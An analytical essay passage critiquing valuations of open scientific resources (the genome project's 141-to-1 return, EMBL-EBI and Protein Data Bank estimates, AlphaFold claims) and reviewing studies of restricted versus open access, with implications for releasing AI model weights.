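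US government guidance supports Weinberg's position. In *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992), the White House Office of Management and Budget instructs federal agencies to leave output multipliers out of the benefits when they assess a programme. Agencies should generally assume that the people and equipment would otherwise have been in use elsewhere. On that assumption, a biochemist hired by the genome project would otherwise have done other research, and the value of that research is the real cost of hiring her. The office prefers to measure benefits by the extra value users get beyond the price they pay, which is closer to what the surveys behind the EMBL-EBI valuations are meant to estimate.

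An exception applies when many people are out of work, because new spending may then create jobs without taking workers from other work. OMB's *Guidelines and Discount Rates for Benefit-Cost Analysis of Federal Programs* (2023) recognised this possibility, but the budget director, Russell Vought, revoked that version and restored the 1992 one in April 2025, in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*. The exception might justify some of Battelle's multiplier for the recession after 2008, but not the full multiplier for every year since 1988. It is also irrelevant to whether the genome project caused the industry's growth.

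Greg Lucier, the chief executive of Life Technologies, replied to the critics that the method was "actually pretty conservative". He was right about some of the inputs. For instance, Battelle put drug companies' total research spending in 2010 at $45.5 billion, when their trade association reported $67.4 billion, so the team didn't always choose the highest available number. But cautious inputs don't answer Weinberg's objection, because the wage bill is a cost however conservatively it is estimated.

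Grueber defended the input-output model as the best way to get a "big-picture sense" of the project's effects. He accepted that the money could have paid for tax cuts instead, but told Drake that the team "weren't getting engaged in that discussion". This is a fair defence of a study of economic activity, but in making it he concedes the objection to calling the result a return on investment, since an investor wants to know whether the money would have done more good elsewhere.

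Barry Bozeman, a science-policy analyst at the University of Georgia, was more sympathetic. He thought it "really, really daunting" to put a valid number on such a complex programme, and said that studies of this kind are often hard to repeat. He expected the result to persuade few academics but to help people who already wanted more funding. Battelle set out its data sources and main assumptions, which partly addresses his concern about repeatability. Another team would still have to decide which companies owed their business to the genome, and the result depends largely on that decision.

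The replies are weakest on how much of the industry to credit to the project. Tripp told Akst, in *Billion dollar babies of the human genome*, that nobody could attribute all of it to the project, but that the project was "foundational", as the US military's ARPANET was for the internet. The comparison is reasonable, but it counts against the figure of 141, because few people would credit ARPANET's budget with every sale made by an internet company, and Battelle's calculation does the equivalent for genomics. In *Exploring the Health, Scientific and Economic Value of Biomedical Research* (Tripp, 2013), a presentation to an NIH advisory board, Tripp listed dividing credit among the technologies in a product as one of the difficulties of valuing NIH research. The genome study had avoided this difficulty by relying on the industry's agreement that the project was foundational.

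The economist Julia Lane made the same objection to the 2013 update. *Did the human genome project really have a trillion dollar impact* (2013) reports that she accepted some of the calculations as standard but asked why the government was investing in anything else if the impact really was a trillion dollars.

### Sequencing, public funding and open release

Even if all these problems were fixed, the figure would still combine the value of the genome sequence, of public funding and of openness. Each would need its own comparison. To value the sequence, economists would compare the actual world with one in which scientists read the genome years later or not at all. To value public funding, they would ask what companies would have done without it. Celera, a private company, produced its own draft during the public project, so some version of the sequence might have existed anyway. To value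 openness, they would compare the open sequence with the same sequence under restricted access, as PathOS recommends.

Battelle made none of these comparisons, and its method would have produced a large return even if the project had sold its data. If the government had spent the same $5.6 billion and then charged for subscriptions, the laboratories would have paid the same wages and bought the same machines, so the first $16.8 billion of output would not have changed. The $21.5 billion from later federal research would also have been the same if Congress had funded that research equally. Battelle would still have counted the employees of companies that bought subscriptions, and the subscription fees would have been additional sales.

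Charging for the data would probably have kept some companies out. If the industry had been a tenth smaller as a result, the ratio would have been about 128 to 1. If it had been half as large, the ratio would still have been 74 to 1, and someone could have cited that as proof that selling genomic data brings enormous returns. Battelle had no data on how the industry would have fared if access had required a subscription. It notes that the project posted its sequences online every day so that researchers could use them immediately, but it does not estimate the value of doing so.

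The figure of 141 includes sales by companies that did not give their data away. Battelle names Celera, which sold access to its sequences, among the private ventures that marked the start of the industry. Celera's output raises the return that Coral uses to argue for open AI.

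## How the EMBL-EBI and Protein Data Bank valuations are calculated

The EMBL-EBI valuations avoid the main fault of Battelle's study because they try to measure what users gain rather than what laboratories and companies spend. EMBL-EBI has commissioned three. Neil Beagrie, a consultant on digital archives, and John Houghton, an economist, set out the method in *The Value and Impact of the European Bioinformatics Institute* (2016) and applied it again in *Data-driven discovery* (2021). Frontier Economics adapted their method for the 2026 study. Most of the figures are calculated by multiplying an average answer from a survey of users by an estimated number of users, then dividing the total by the yearly cost of running the resources.

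### From internet addresses to users

EMBL-EBI doesn't ask visitors to register, so it can count the internet addresses that connect to its website but not the people behind them. It recorded 41 million addresses in 2024. One person can account for dozens in a year, because phones, homes and offices have separate addresses and internet providers keep reassigning them. Frontier Economics estimated the number of users in four steps:

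1. Divide by 80, the overcount that Fomitchev found in 2010 when he analysed a year of web traffic. This leaves 512,500.
2. Add 5% for people who download data by routes that the web logs miss.
3. Add 5% for people who share an address, since the 2,563 survey responses came from 2,450 addresses.
4. Take off 9 percentage points for the growth of hybrid working since the pandemic, which gives each person more addresses.

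The last three corrections nearly cancel out, leaving about 520,000 users, so the estimate depends almost entirely on dividing the number of addresses by 80. Mishra and colleagues found in 2020 that people keep an IP address for 9.3 days on average, which implies about 40 addresses a year. Dividing by 40 would double the number of users and every estimate of benefit. But address counts can include automated visits, as Beagrie and Houghton warn, and none of the four steps deals with those separately.

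The 2021 study also started from about 41 million addresses, recorded in 2020. Beagrie and Houghton made a larger deduction for home working and arrived at 450,000 to 500,000 users. Frontier Economics report that the user base has since grown by 4% to 15%, and give this as the main reason total willingness to pay has risen. But the raw count of addresses hardly changed, so the growth comes from the corrections.

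The 2016 estimate of 198,000 users is even harder to compare. It started from 10.8 million addresses, which EMBL-EBI had counted separately for each of 39 services. Beagrie and Houghton divided by 7 (Fomitchev's overcount for a month), adjusted for shared addresses, and divided by 9, the number of services that a typical respondent used. Part of the increase to 520,000 comes from the change of method, though use of EMBL-EBI probably also grew a great deal after 2016.

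### What users say they would pay

Frontier Economics asked users to imagine that access was no longer free and to name the most they would pay each year to keep it. From the 798 answers, it removed one negative number, zeros from people who objected in principle to charging for scientific data, and answers more than three standard deviations from the mean. The remaining 761 answers averaged £3,352. Multiplying this average by 520,000 users gives £1.7 billion a year, or 16 times the yearly cost of about £110 million.

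The median answer was £89, so half of the respondents would pay that much or less. In all three studies, the median multiplied by the number of users is less than the yearly cost.

| Study | Mean answer | Total using the mean | Ratio to cost | Median answer | Total using the median | Ratio to cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | £1,628 | £322 million | 6.8 | £126 | £25 million | 0.5 |
| 2021 | £2,757 | £1.25 billion | 11 | £200 | £91 million | 0.8 |
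| 2026 | £3,352 | £1.7 billion | 16 | £89 | £46 million | 0.4 |

The mean is the right average for estimating a service's total value. If nine people would pay £50 each for a service and a tenth would pay £30,000, the service is worth £30,450 to the ten of them. Ten times the mean gives that total, while ten times the median gives £500. Beagrie and Houghton note in a footnote that the mean is the only average that takes every stated preference into account.

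A total based on the mean is only as reliable as the largest answers. In the 2026 survey, the lower half of the 761 respondents accounted for less than 2% of the total. Each respondent represents about 680 users, so seven people who each answered £10,000 would add £48 million, more than the median implies for all 520,000 users.

Some of the large answers may well be accurate, because a group leader can spend far more on data than a student can. The question asked about individual access, but one respondent based their answer on the grant money they could secure, while another gave a personal limit and thought an employer would pay more. If a group leader answers for a whole laboratory and her students answer for themselves, scaling up the survey counts the laboratory's budget more than once.

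Only 9% of the 571 people who explained their answers started from the benefit they received. More than a third started from what they or their institution could afford, and 21% from the price of other subscriptions, such as ChatGPT or Netflix. Another 17% guessed or gave no clear basis. When Frontier Economics excluded the guesses, the mean rose slightly to £3,484. Guesswork therefore doesn't explain the high average, though the other answers may still be inaccurate.

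Between 2021 and 2026, the median answer fell from £241 to £89 in 2025 prices, while the mean barely changed, from £3,335 to £3,352. Frontier Economics conclude from the rising total that the benefits to users have continued to grow, but the fall in the median suggests that the benefit to the typical respondent shrank.

The same answers can be used to estimate roughly how much value would be lost behind a paywall. A fee of £90 a year would shut out at least half of the users, or 260,000 people. Since none of that half would pay more than £89, the loss would be at most £23 million of the £1.7 billion. By this measure, a closed EMBL-EBI would keep almost all of its value, partly because willingness to pay gives little weight to people with little money, however much they need the data. The measure also leaves out anything the excluded users would have discovered or contributed.

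### Time saved and time spent

In its online summary of the 2026 study, EMBL-EBI gives a single ratio, 108 to 1, which is based on the time users say they save. Frontier Economics asked users how much time access to EMBL-EBI saves them each day. It discarded implausible answers, such as more than 12 hours, and averaged the other 749 to get 2.2 hours a day, or 11 hours a week.

Each hour is valued at £46, which is Beagrie and Houghton's 2021 figure adjusted for inflation. They derived that figure from British salaries for each type of job, added 30% for employers' other costs, and corrected for income levels in each respondent's country. At £46 an hour, the total is about £22,700 per user per year, and £11.8 billion for all users.

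The median saving was 2 hours a day, close to the mean, so a few large answers can't explain this total. But respondents had to imagine working without resources that many of them have always had. Of the 398 who explained their answers, 27% said they couldn't or wouldn't make an estimate, and another 11% guessed. Only 14% had calculated or compared anything. Leaving out the first two groups lowers the average only to 2.1 hours, but people who have never tried working without EMBL-EBI could easily share the same mistaken impression.

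Respondents also reported spending about 1.1 hours a day with EMBL-EBI's data and tools, so by their estimates each hour of use saves them two hours. That is believable for someone who finds in five minutes what would take a day to find elsewhere, but less so as an average for all 520,000 users, some of whom visit only a few times a year.

People who volunteer for a survey are probably heavier users than those who don't. The 2016 study found evidence of this, as respondents reported 631 uses per internet address, against 513 in the web logs. Beagrie and Houghton calculated that correcting for the difference would cut total willingness to pay from £322 million to £262 million, but they kept the higher figure as their headline. Frontier Economics could not make this correction. They point out that respondents come from much the same countries as users in the logs, but a survey can match on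 country and still reach mostly heavy users.

Even so, the survey is good evidence that the resources are worth more than they cost to run. The running cost of £110 million is about £212 for each of the 520,000 users. At £46 an hour, an average user covers that by saving less than five hours a year, and respondents say they save that much in little more than two days. If they overstated their savings fiftyfold, the benefits would still be twice the cost. The survey is much weaker evidence for the exact benefit-to-cost ratio of 108.

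Frontier Economics also valued the time that people spend using the resources, which came to £5.8 billion, or 53 times the cost. They reason that nobody would spend an hour worth £46 on something worth less to them. This gives a minimum for the value users get from the resources, but not for their net gain, which is what remains after subtracting the value of their time. Someone who spends an hour worth £46 to get a result worth £50 gains only £4. If the website became slower and people spent longer on it to get the same results, the measured benefit would rise. Frontier Economics acknowledge that a better service can lower this figure, and call it an imperfect proxy.

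A narrower version counts only the time spent finding and obtaining data. At 5 minutes a visit and 199 visits a year, it comes to about £400 million, or 4 times the cost. Frontier Economics used medians here because a few extreme answers had pulled the mean time up to 16 hours. It used the mean for willingness to pay, though those answers were also very uneven.

The published figures for time and research returns have all risen since 2016, partly because the methods changed. These are the totals each study first published, not adjusted for inflation.

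| Measure | 2016 study | 2021 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved | £1 billion to £5 billion | £2.6 billion to £11 billion | £11.8 billion |
| Time spent | £2.3 billion | £5.5 billion | £5.8 billion |
| Yearly return on research | £0.9 billion | £2.2 billion | £6.3 billion |

The earlier studies asked respondents for a percentage improvement in efficiency. Respondents could have meant a percentage of all their research time or only of their time with data, so the studies gave ranges for the value of time saved. Frontier Economics asked for hours instead, which is clearer. To show a trend, it took the midpoint of each earlier range and adjusted it for inflation, which gave a 44% increase since 2021. But if respondents in 2021 meant all their research time, the value of time saved has fallen, because the top of the 2021 range is about £13 billion in 2025 prices. The value of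 time spent did fall, from £6.7 billion to £5.8 billion in 2025 prices.

### The return on enabled research

The fourth estimate treats researchers' time as an investment that benefits the rest of society. Frontier Economics calculated it as follows:

1. Take the £5.8 billion of time spent with the resources and keep 67% of it, the share of respondents who said they could not readily replace the resource they used most. This gives £3.9 billion.
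2. Add the £11.8 billion of time saved, on the assumption that people use it for more research. The total is £15.7 billion.
3. Multiply by a social rate of return of 40%, which gives £6.3 billion a year.

Studies of research and development in general typically find returns of 20% to 60%, and Beagrie and Houghton used the middle of that range, 40%. Nobody measured the return for research that uses EMBL-EBI. Frontier Economics reviewed more recent studies and kept the 40%. The result would be £3.1 billion with a 20% return and £9.4 billion with a 60% return.

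Three quarters of the £6.3 billion comes from the time that survey respondents said they saved, so if they exaggerated, the figure is too high. Frontier Economics has some evidence that people put the saved time into research. Respondents spent 31 hours a week on research in both 2021 and 2025, while the savings they reported went up. But this assumes that the reported savings are real.

The 67% is also high because it includes people who said they could find or re-create what they needed, but only with significant extra time and effort. Only 29% said it would be impossible to find an equivalent elsewhere. Counting only work that could not have happened at all would reduce the yearly return to £5.4 billion or less.

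The two earlier studies took 40% of the time spent. The same method would give £2.3 billion for 2026, less than the 2021 figure after inflation. The 2026 estimate is £6.3 billion because it also counts the time saved. Frontier Economics recalculated the earlier results with the new method, getting £2.1 billion and £4.9 billion, so its comparison over time is consistent.

The projected return over the life of the knowledge that a year's research creates is £14 billion to £44 billion. The lower figure assumes the knowledge is useful for 20 years and loses 15% of its value each year, as is common for company research. The higher figure assumes 30 years and 5%, which suits public research better. The 2021 study cautions that the returns come from later research and its use, and "cannot be directly attributed" to EMBL-EBI's resources, which are only one contributor. This caution applies to all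 these estimates.

### What the cost includes

EMBL-EBI reported spending £75 million on its data resources in 2024, including a share of its buildings, equipment and central services. Partner institutions also contribute staff and facilities that don't appear in its accounts. Frontier Economics describe adding 30% for these contributions, but that gives only £98 million before inflation. Their total of about £110 million fits better if partners provide 30% of the whole, as Beagrie and Houghton assumed in 2021. The choice between these two calculations changes the ratios by less than a tenth. Leaving partners out has a larger effect on the 2016 study, which divided by EMBL-EBI's own costs of £47 million. If partners provided 30% of the total, the 2016 ratio for willingness to pay would fall from 6.8 to about 5.

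None of the three studies includes the cost of creating the data. Beagrie and Houghton treat it as a sunk cost because researchers would have incurred it whether or not an archive stored the results. They treat most of the work of depositing data the same way, because journals and funders usually require deposit.

Leaving out the cost of producing the data is reasonable for a funder deciding whether to keep EMBL-EBI running next year, because closing the archive would not recover that money. But the benefits, such as the 11 hours a week saved, depend on the data as well as the archive. If 10,000 new protein structures cost $100,000 each, laboratories would spend $1 billion, several times EMBL-EBI's yearly budget. The ratios therefore can't show whether producing data and giving them away is worth the full cost, which limits their use for a model whose developer must first pay to train it.

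The studies also value all the resources together. In the 2026 survey, 24% of respondents named UniProt as the resource they used most, 18% named the genome browser Ensembl and 8% the AlphaFold Database. These percentages are not enough to calculate the AlphaFold Database's share of the £1.7 billion. Frontier Economics' separate case study of the database compares research papers and does not estimate the database's monetary value.

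### How cautious the estimates are

Frontier Economics calls its estimates conservative, mainly because they count only people who use EMBL-EBI directly. Of the respondents who maintain other databases or tools based on EMBL-EBI data, 11% said that these have more than 10,000 users a year. Those users are not counted unless they also visit EMBL-EBI. The web logs also miss some people who reach the data through cloud providers, because they may share a single address.

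Frontier Economics asked respondents for the smallest payment they would accept to give up access for a year, because people's budgets limit what they say they would pay. The mean answer was about £1 million and the median was £436. Frontier Economics set the mean aside because using it would have given an absurd total of more than £500 billion a year.

These are good reasons to think that the estimated number of people who benefit is too low. They don't show that the estimated value per person is also too low, since that depends on volunteers' answers to hypothetical questions, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. Both estimates affect the total, so a database with a million users who each save an hour a month is worth much less than one with half a million users who each save two hours a day.

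EMBL-EBI commissioned the studies and has an interest in the results, which it uses to argue for sustained funding. It also supplied the web logs, the cost figures and the estimate of what partners contribute. Frontier Economics nevertheless published the assumptions, the medians and the rules for discarding answers, so readers can check the calculations. The choice of headline is easier to criticise, because EMBL-EBI's summary reports that the benefits are 108 times the cost but omits the ratios of 53 and 16 from the same study.

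### Replacing the Protein Data Bank

Replacement cost values a collection at what it would cost to produce again. Sullivan and colleagues at Rutgers University used this method in 2017 to estimate that replicating the Protein Data Bank would cost $12 billion, according to RCSB PDB's *Impact*. *Impact* now estimates more than $20 billion, based on over 200,000 measured structures at an average of $100,000 each.

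The calculation needs no survey, and the cost of an experiment is easier to establish than the value of a database. But it measures what laboratories would have to spend to redo the experiments, which equals the archive's value only if they would choose to spend it. Rutgers' *President Carter fought cancer with help from worldwide open access archive* goes too far in describing the 2017 figure as the value of the data that would be lost if the archive vanished. Many institutions hold copies, so most of the data would survive. Even if every copy disappeared, scientists would not redo every experiment, because many entries repeat earlier measurements and some would interest no one today.

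Suppose a structure costs $100,000 to measure and is worth $5,000 to the people who might use it. If the archive lost the file, nobody would measure the structure again, and the loss would be $5,000. If the structure were worth $1 million, someone would pay to measure it again, and the loss would be $100,000 plus the harm done by the delay. Apart from that harm, replacement cost is the most that users could lose, and their actual loss can be much lower.

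Beagrie and Houghton used a narrower version of this idea in their 2021 study of EMBL-EBI. They asked users whether they could have found the data elsewhere or created them, and how long it would have taken. They counted savings only for users who said they could, which came to about £4.5 billion a year. People who say they could re-create a dataset would not necessarily do so, but the calculation does exclude work that users thought they could not have done.

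Rutgers also puts the economic impact of the American branch's services at more than $5.5 billion a year. Sullivan and colleagues took their methods and many of their numbers from the 2016 study of EMBL-EBI, according to Beagrie and Houghton, and recommended a full survey of the Protein Data Bank's own users. Economists call this method benefit transfer, which means applying a value measured in one setting to another where nobody has measured it. It is fairly safe between two archives with similar users, but it carries over any mistakes in the original study.

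### Hundreds of millions of research years

Replacement cost gives badly wrong valuations when the items are predictions. Google DeepMind credits the AlphaFold Database with potentially saving "hundreds of millions of years in research time". It doesn't show a calculation, but on the same web page it cites more than 200 million predicted structures and says that working out one by experiment can take several years. At even one year each, 200 million structures would take 200 million research years.

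The AlphaFold database can have saved 200 million years of work only if someone would otherwise have spent that time. Researchers worldwide had measured only about 180,000 structures before AlphaFold 2, by Frontier Economics' count. At 20,000 a year, measuring 200 million would take 10,000 years. The database has just over three million users, according to Google DeepMind, so they would have had to save an average of more than 60 years of work each since 2021.

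Google DeepMind's dollar figures are also inconsistent. It says that one structure can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so replacing 200 million structures at that price would cost at least $20 trillion. Yet it puts the savings at "millions of dollars", which would be only a few cents for each research year it says was saved.

The same method overstates the value of predicted structures far more than it does the value of measured ones. Each structure in the Protein Data Bank is there because someone thought it was worth paying for an experiment. AlphaFold 2 predicted structures for almost every known protein because each extra prediction cost very little. No one would have measured most of those proteins, so the value of their predicted structures depends on what people can do with them, and may be large for some and zero for others.

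A fair estimate of research time saved would count only the experiments that scientists would otherwise have carried out. If there were 10,000 of these and each took three years, the saving would be 30,000 research years. That would be a large return on a free database, but less than a six-thousandth of 200 million. It would still overstate the saving where laboratories need the experiment to confirm what the model predicts.

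## Studies that compare open with restricted access

None of the archive valuations compares an open archive with a restricted one. Such comparisons are rarely possible because an owner usually sets one policy for everything it holds. The studies that do compare open with restricted access rely on episodes in which some genes, places or laboratory mice became easier to study while others did not. These studies count later papers and products, so their results are hard to compare with a benefit-cost ratio, but they come much closer than the valuations to measuring the effect of openness.

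### Genes under contract

By the time Celera published its draft of the human genome in 2001, it had sequenced 1,682 genes, about 6% of the total, that the public project had not. The public project sequenced them in 2002 and 2003. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams 2010) compares later research on these genes with research on genes that were public from the start.

Anyone could view Celera's sequences on its website or order a free DVD after agreeing not to sell the data or pass them on, and academics could use them in non-commercial research and publish the results. Larger institutions paid for fuller use. Drug companies reportedly spent $5 million to $15 million a year, and universities $7,500 to $15,000 for each laboratory. A company that wanted to sell a product based on a Celera gene also had to negotiate a licence. Customers knew that the same sequences would be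 free by 2003, but Craig Venter, who led Celera, said they "didn't want to wait for it".

Between 2001 and 2009, the average Celera gene appeared in 1.2 papers linking it to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for public genes sequenced in the same year. By 2009, laboratories offered a diagnostic test for 3.0% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the public ones. Part of this gap arose because the public project sequenced genes of known medical importance first, such as the gene for Huntington's disease. Once Williams adjusts for each gene's location and for how much scientists had published about it before 2001, the gap in papers shrinks from 0.88 to 0.26, or 12% of the average for all genes. The gap in diagnostic tests shrinks less, to 22% of the average.

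This kind of adjustment can miss things that scientists knew about a gene but had not published, so Williams also followed the same genes over time. While Celera's terms applied, a gene had 0.11 fewer papers a year than it would otherwise have had, a drop of about 45% relative to the average. After the restriction ended, the number of papers a year rose and stayed at the higher level. If researchers had finished their work earlier and waited to publish, the number would have spiked just after the restriction ended and then fallen.

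Her cleanest comparison uses only Celera's genes. The public project re-sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier publications on a gene did not predict the year it was re-sequenced. The genes re-sequenced in 2002 had more papers that year, and the rest had a similar rise in 2003. After that, both groups had about the same number of papers each year, but the genes re-sequenced in 2003 remained less likely to have a known link to a trait. The results fit a simple account in which an extra year under contract meant a year of lost research that scientists never made up.

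Williams puts the loss at 20% to 30% of later research and product development. This is a fair summary of her separate estimates, which run from 12% to 45%. She also calculates that 1,400 more papers and 40 more diagnostic tests would have existed by 2009 if Celera's genes had matched the public ones. That calculation uses the unadjusted gap, so it is probably too high.

Her study compares outcomes under Celera's contracts with what would have happened if Celera had done the same sequencing but the genes had been public, for instance because a government had bought out its rights. The equivalent for a model would be to pay the developer to release weights it had already trained. The study does not show that the world would have been better off without Celera. Many observers thought competition from the company sped up the public project, and Celera might not have entered the race without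 the prospect of selling data.

### Why gene patents had no comparable effect

Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams later asked the same question about patents in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019). They compared human genes in granted US patent applications with genes in rejected ones. Because the patent office might have granted the more valuable applications, they also made a comparison based on which examiner happened to handle each application, since some examiners approve far more than others. Neither comparison showed an important effect of patents on later scientific papers, clinical trials or diagnostic tests.

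The two genome studies can both be right because they examine different restrictions. A patent applicant has to disclose the invention, so scientists could read the gene sequence whether or not the patent office granted the patent. Sampat and Williams measured only the effect of the owner's right to stop others from using it. Celera's contract restricted access to the data themselves, and nobody could look at a sequence without first accepting its conditions. One scientist told Williams that she was unsure whether the ban on redistribution prevented her from sharing the data with her own graduate students. Such uncertainty may have deterred researchers whose plans were legal.

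Williams suggests other ways Celera's terms could have deterred companies. To get a licence, a drug company had to describe its idea to Celera, which made gene-based products itself and could have copied it. Negotiations also tended to come after the company had paid for the research, when it could no longer credibly threaten to walk away. But gene patent holders have the same advantages, so these problems do not explain why patents made so little difference. Control over the data is a better explanation, and it also fits surveys Williams cites, in which restricted access to materials, data and software influenced which projects biomedical researchers chose.

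If models work the same way as biological data, withholding weights will hold back more research than publishing them under a restrictive licence. The evidence is indirect, because Celera both controlled the data and limited their use, and nobody has estimated the two effects separately.

### A price cut for satellite images

Landsat, a series of American satellites, has photographed the Earth since 1972. From 1985 to 1995 a private operator ran the programme, charged $4,400 an image and prohibited sharing. When the government took the programme back, the price fell to $2,500 and scientists could share their images with one another. *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) estimates that a typical study needed at least six images, which would have cost $26,400 before the change and $15,000 after it. A scientist whose colleague already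 had the right images might now pay nothing. Access was still only partly open, since Landsat data did not become free for everyone until 2008 (*Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy*).

Lower prices affected the whole world at once, so Nagaraj and colleagues needed a comparison group. They divided the Earth's surface into blocks about 115 miles across, one for each Landsat image location. Clouds and technical faults had left some blocks with few usable images by 1985, so lower prices should matter less there. They used about 24,000 papers that mention Landsat to compare blocks that had above-median coverage with the rest, before and after 1995.

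Papers on the well-covered blocks tripled relative to the others, and highly cited papers rose sixfold. The chance that a block had any paper at all in a given year rose by about half. Together with the tripling, this implies that a block with any papers in a given year had roughly twice as many as before, on average. The starting average was only 0.15 papers per block per year, so a small number of extra studies can produce a large multiple. But the paper also compares Landsat research with more than 50,000 other papers in earth and environmental science, and again finds that Landsat research grew faster after 1995.

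Academics faced a much higher barrier here than with Celera, which let them use its data for free in non-commercial research. Academics also had no other source of satellite images until the early 1990s. Both facts may help explain why the effect was several times larger than that of freeing Celera's genes.

Much of the growth came from universities outside the world's top 50 and from poorer countries. Papers by newcomers to Landsat were 15% more likely than those by established users to cover a place that nobody had studied with it, and they introduced more previously unused words per abstract (2.49 against 1.73). One group of Chinese researchers used the images to study a freshwater snail that spreads disease in Sichuan, a subject that Western users had not taken up. Nagaraj and colleagues do not claim that cheaper access caused all of these patterns. Research in China was expanding quickly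 in those years anyway.

### Mice and cell collections

Biologists use mice with altered genes to study human diseases. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two ways of making them. Onco technology inserts genes that make a mouse prone to cancer or another disease, and Cre-lox technology switches off a gene in one tissue or organ. Few institutions signed DuPont's licence, which required researchers to report their progress every year, limited informal swapping of mice between laboratories, and entitled the company to a share of revenue from any resulting commercial product.

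The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) persuaded DuPont to relax these terms for academics, for Cre-lox mice in 1998 and for Onco mice in 1999. Researchers then only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee for the mouse, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). The Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit mouse repository in Maine, bred and shipped the animals.

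Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, measured the effect through citations, because scientists who use a mouse normally cite the paper that first described it. Of the 2,171 such papers in their sample, only 130 describe Cre-lox or Onco mice. Most of the others describe "knock-out" mice, in which researchers have deleted a gene. The University of Utah held a patent on that method too but never enforced it, so these mice were available throughout. Citations to the knock-out papers therefore indicate what would probably have happened to citations of the Cre-lox and Onco papers without the agreements.

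Citations to the newly opened mice rose by 30% relative to the comparison group, excluding the first two years to allow time for new research to be published. The increase was 22% in the next three years and 43% after that. It was larger for Cre-lox mice (47%), which researchers had struggled to obtain, than for Onco mice (27%), which the Jackson Laboratory had already been supplying in defiance of DuPont. This difference suggests that access to the material mattered more than permission to use it, as one would expect from the two genome studies, though the Cre-lox figure is based on only 28 mice.

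The kind of restriction also seems to have affected which research it discouraged. Opening access to Cre-lox mice increased citations in basic science journals. Scientists could already get Onco mice but might be sued for using them. When that restriction was lifted, the increase came in applied journals, where the legal risk had been greatest.

New users accounted for most of the extra work. Citations by senior scientists who had not cited a given mouse before rose by 38%, while the 13% rise among previous users could have been due to chance. The research also became more varied. Normally, as the papers citing a mouse accumulate, fewer of them introduce a new topic. But for Cre-lox and Onco mice first described in 1992–94, the number of new topic keywords rose again after the agreements (American Economic Association). The paper attributes this to the upfront cost of a licence, which a laboratory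 with a proven line of research will pay more readily than one that wants to try an unusual idea.

The published version of *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) adds that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. This only partly addresses the worry that compulsory openness discourages people from making things in the first place, because DuPont had already paid for the underlying technology and the new mice came from researchers who used it. The matching result for AI would be that scientists keep fine-tuning a released model, which would be little evidence of whether companies keep training new ones.

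*Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants* (2011), by Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern, studies access through biological resource centres, which store living cells and microbes and supply them to laboratories. Furman and Stern followed materials that moved into such a centre from other collections for reasons unrelated to their scientific promise. They found that later research cited the associated papers more than it otherwise would have. Resource centres also verify the identity of their samples and keep them alive for decades. The effect therefore reflects both openness and curation of the kind UniProt's staff provide, so the study is better evidence for funding an archive than for releasing a file.

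### Weights as laboratory tools

Scientists use model weights more like an engineered mouse than like a satellite image. They can look things up in a dataset, but with a mouse or a model they have to run an experiment, which takes equipment and skill. Laboratories also build on both, crossing one strain of mouse with another or fine-tuning a model on their own measurements. Both are hard to replace from scratch. A new line of mice took at least 18 months of laboratory work in the period that Murray and colleagues studied.

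The main difference between mice and model weights is how they are copied. The Jackson Laboratory has to breed and ship every animal, while anyone with a weights file can pass on a perfect copy. Lifting restrictions on weights should therefore benefit more people than lifting them on mice, provided those people can run the model.

That proviso affects who would benefit. The mouse study counted an author as "new" if they had not cited that mouse before, so a new author could well have run an experienced mouse laboratory at a rich university. The study is good evidence that relaxed terms bring in researchers from other projects, but not that they bring in researchers with little money. The satellite study suggests that poorer institutions do gain from cheaper data, but Nagaraj and colleagues note that more recent research on other scientific inputs found that access alone was not enough where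 scientists lacked experience and resources.

If the same holds for biological models, open weights will first help groups that already have processors and computational staff. Laboratories without them should gain more from a database of predictions or a browser version such as ColabFold than from open weights, unless their data are too confidential to send elsewhere.

The studies also predict that open weights would make later research more varied, because an owner who approves each use separately can approve only those that someone thinks worth applying for. Counting papers would miss part of this effect, so a better test would also check whether the papers concern proteins and problems that earlier users had neglected. Hill and Stein find such a shift after AlphaFold 2, with 15% to 40% more basic research on proteins that had lacked a structure. They compare it to the effect of opening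 data such as Landsat's. But their study has no variation in access to AlphaFold 2, so it cannot show how much of the shift depended on openness.

### Tens of per cent and 141 to 1

Williams reports that restriction reduced research by 20% to 30%. That is equivalent to a gain of about 25% to 43% from opening access, which is close to the gain Murray and colleagues report after restriction ended.

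| Study | Restriction | Compared with | Later research when open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | Celera's contract | Public genes, and the same genes once public | About 25% to 43% more |
| Sampat and Williams | Gene patents | Genes in rejected applications | No important difference |
| Nagaraj and colleagues | Landsat's price and sharing ban | Places with fewer usable images | Three times as many papers per place |
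| Murray and colleagues | DuPont's mouse licence | Mice that were always available | 30% more citations |

Apart from the satellite result, these effects are changes of tens of per cent at most. They neither contradict Battelle's 141 to 1 nor show that openness is worth far less than it implies, because the measures are different. Battelle divided sales by public spending, whereas the studies in the table leave out costs and count papers, citations and tests, which have no price. If the extra papers are as good as the rest, 30% more research on a mouse is worth $300,000 when the existing research is worth $1 million, and $300 million when it is worth $1 billion. Turning either figure into a return would also require subtracting what openness cost, such as the licence income that DuPont gave up.

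The percentages may also overstate the total gain, because they measure research on the opened resource relative to research on something else. A biologist who starts using a Cre-lox mouse may drop a project on a knock-out mouse. Williams acknowledges that scientists may have moved from Celera's genes to public ones. If so, the contracts changed the direction of research more than its amount. That can still be a serious loss if the neglected genes were the more important ones, but 30% of the value of all genetics research is not a sound estimate of the benefit of openness.

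### When the estimates would apply to weights

The estimates apply only to a model that has no close substitute. For up to two years, a scientist who didn't like Celera's terms could get those genes only by sequencing them herself. Someone who is refused a model's weights today can often use a rival model or a stored prediction instead. Still, Celera's customers knew that a free substitute was coming, and the delay held back research anyway. If Celera's genes are any guide, a year's wait for an open equivalent of a model could delay the research that needs it by about a year.

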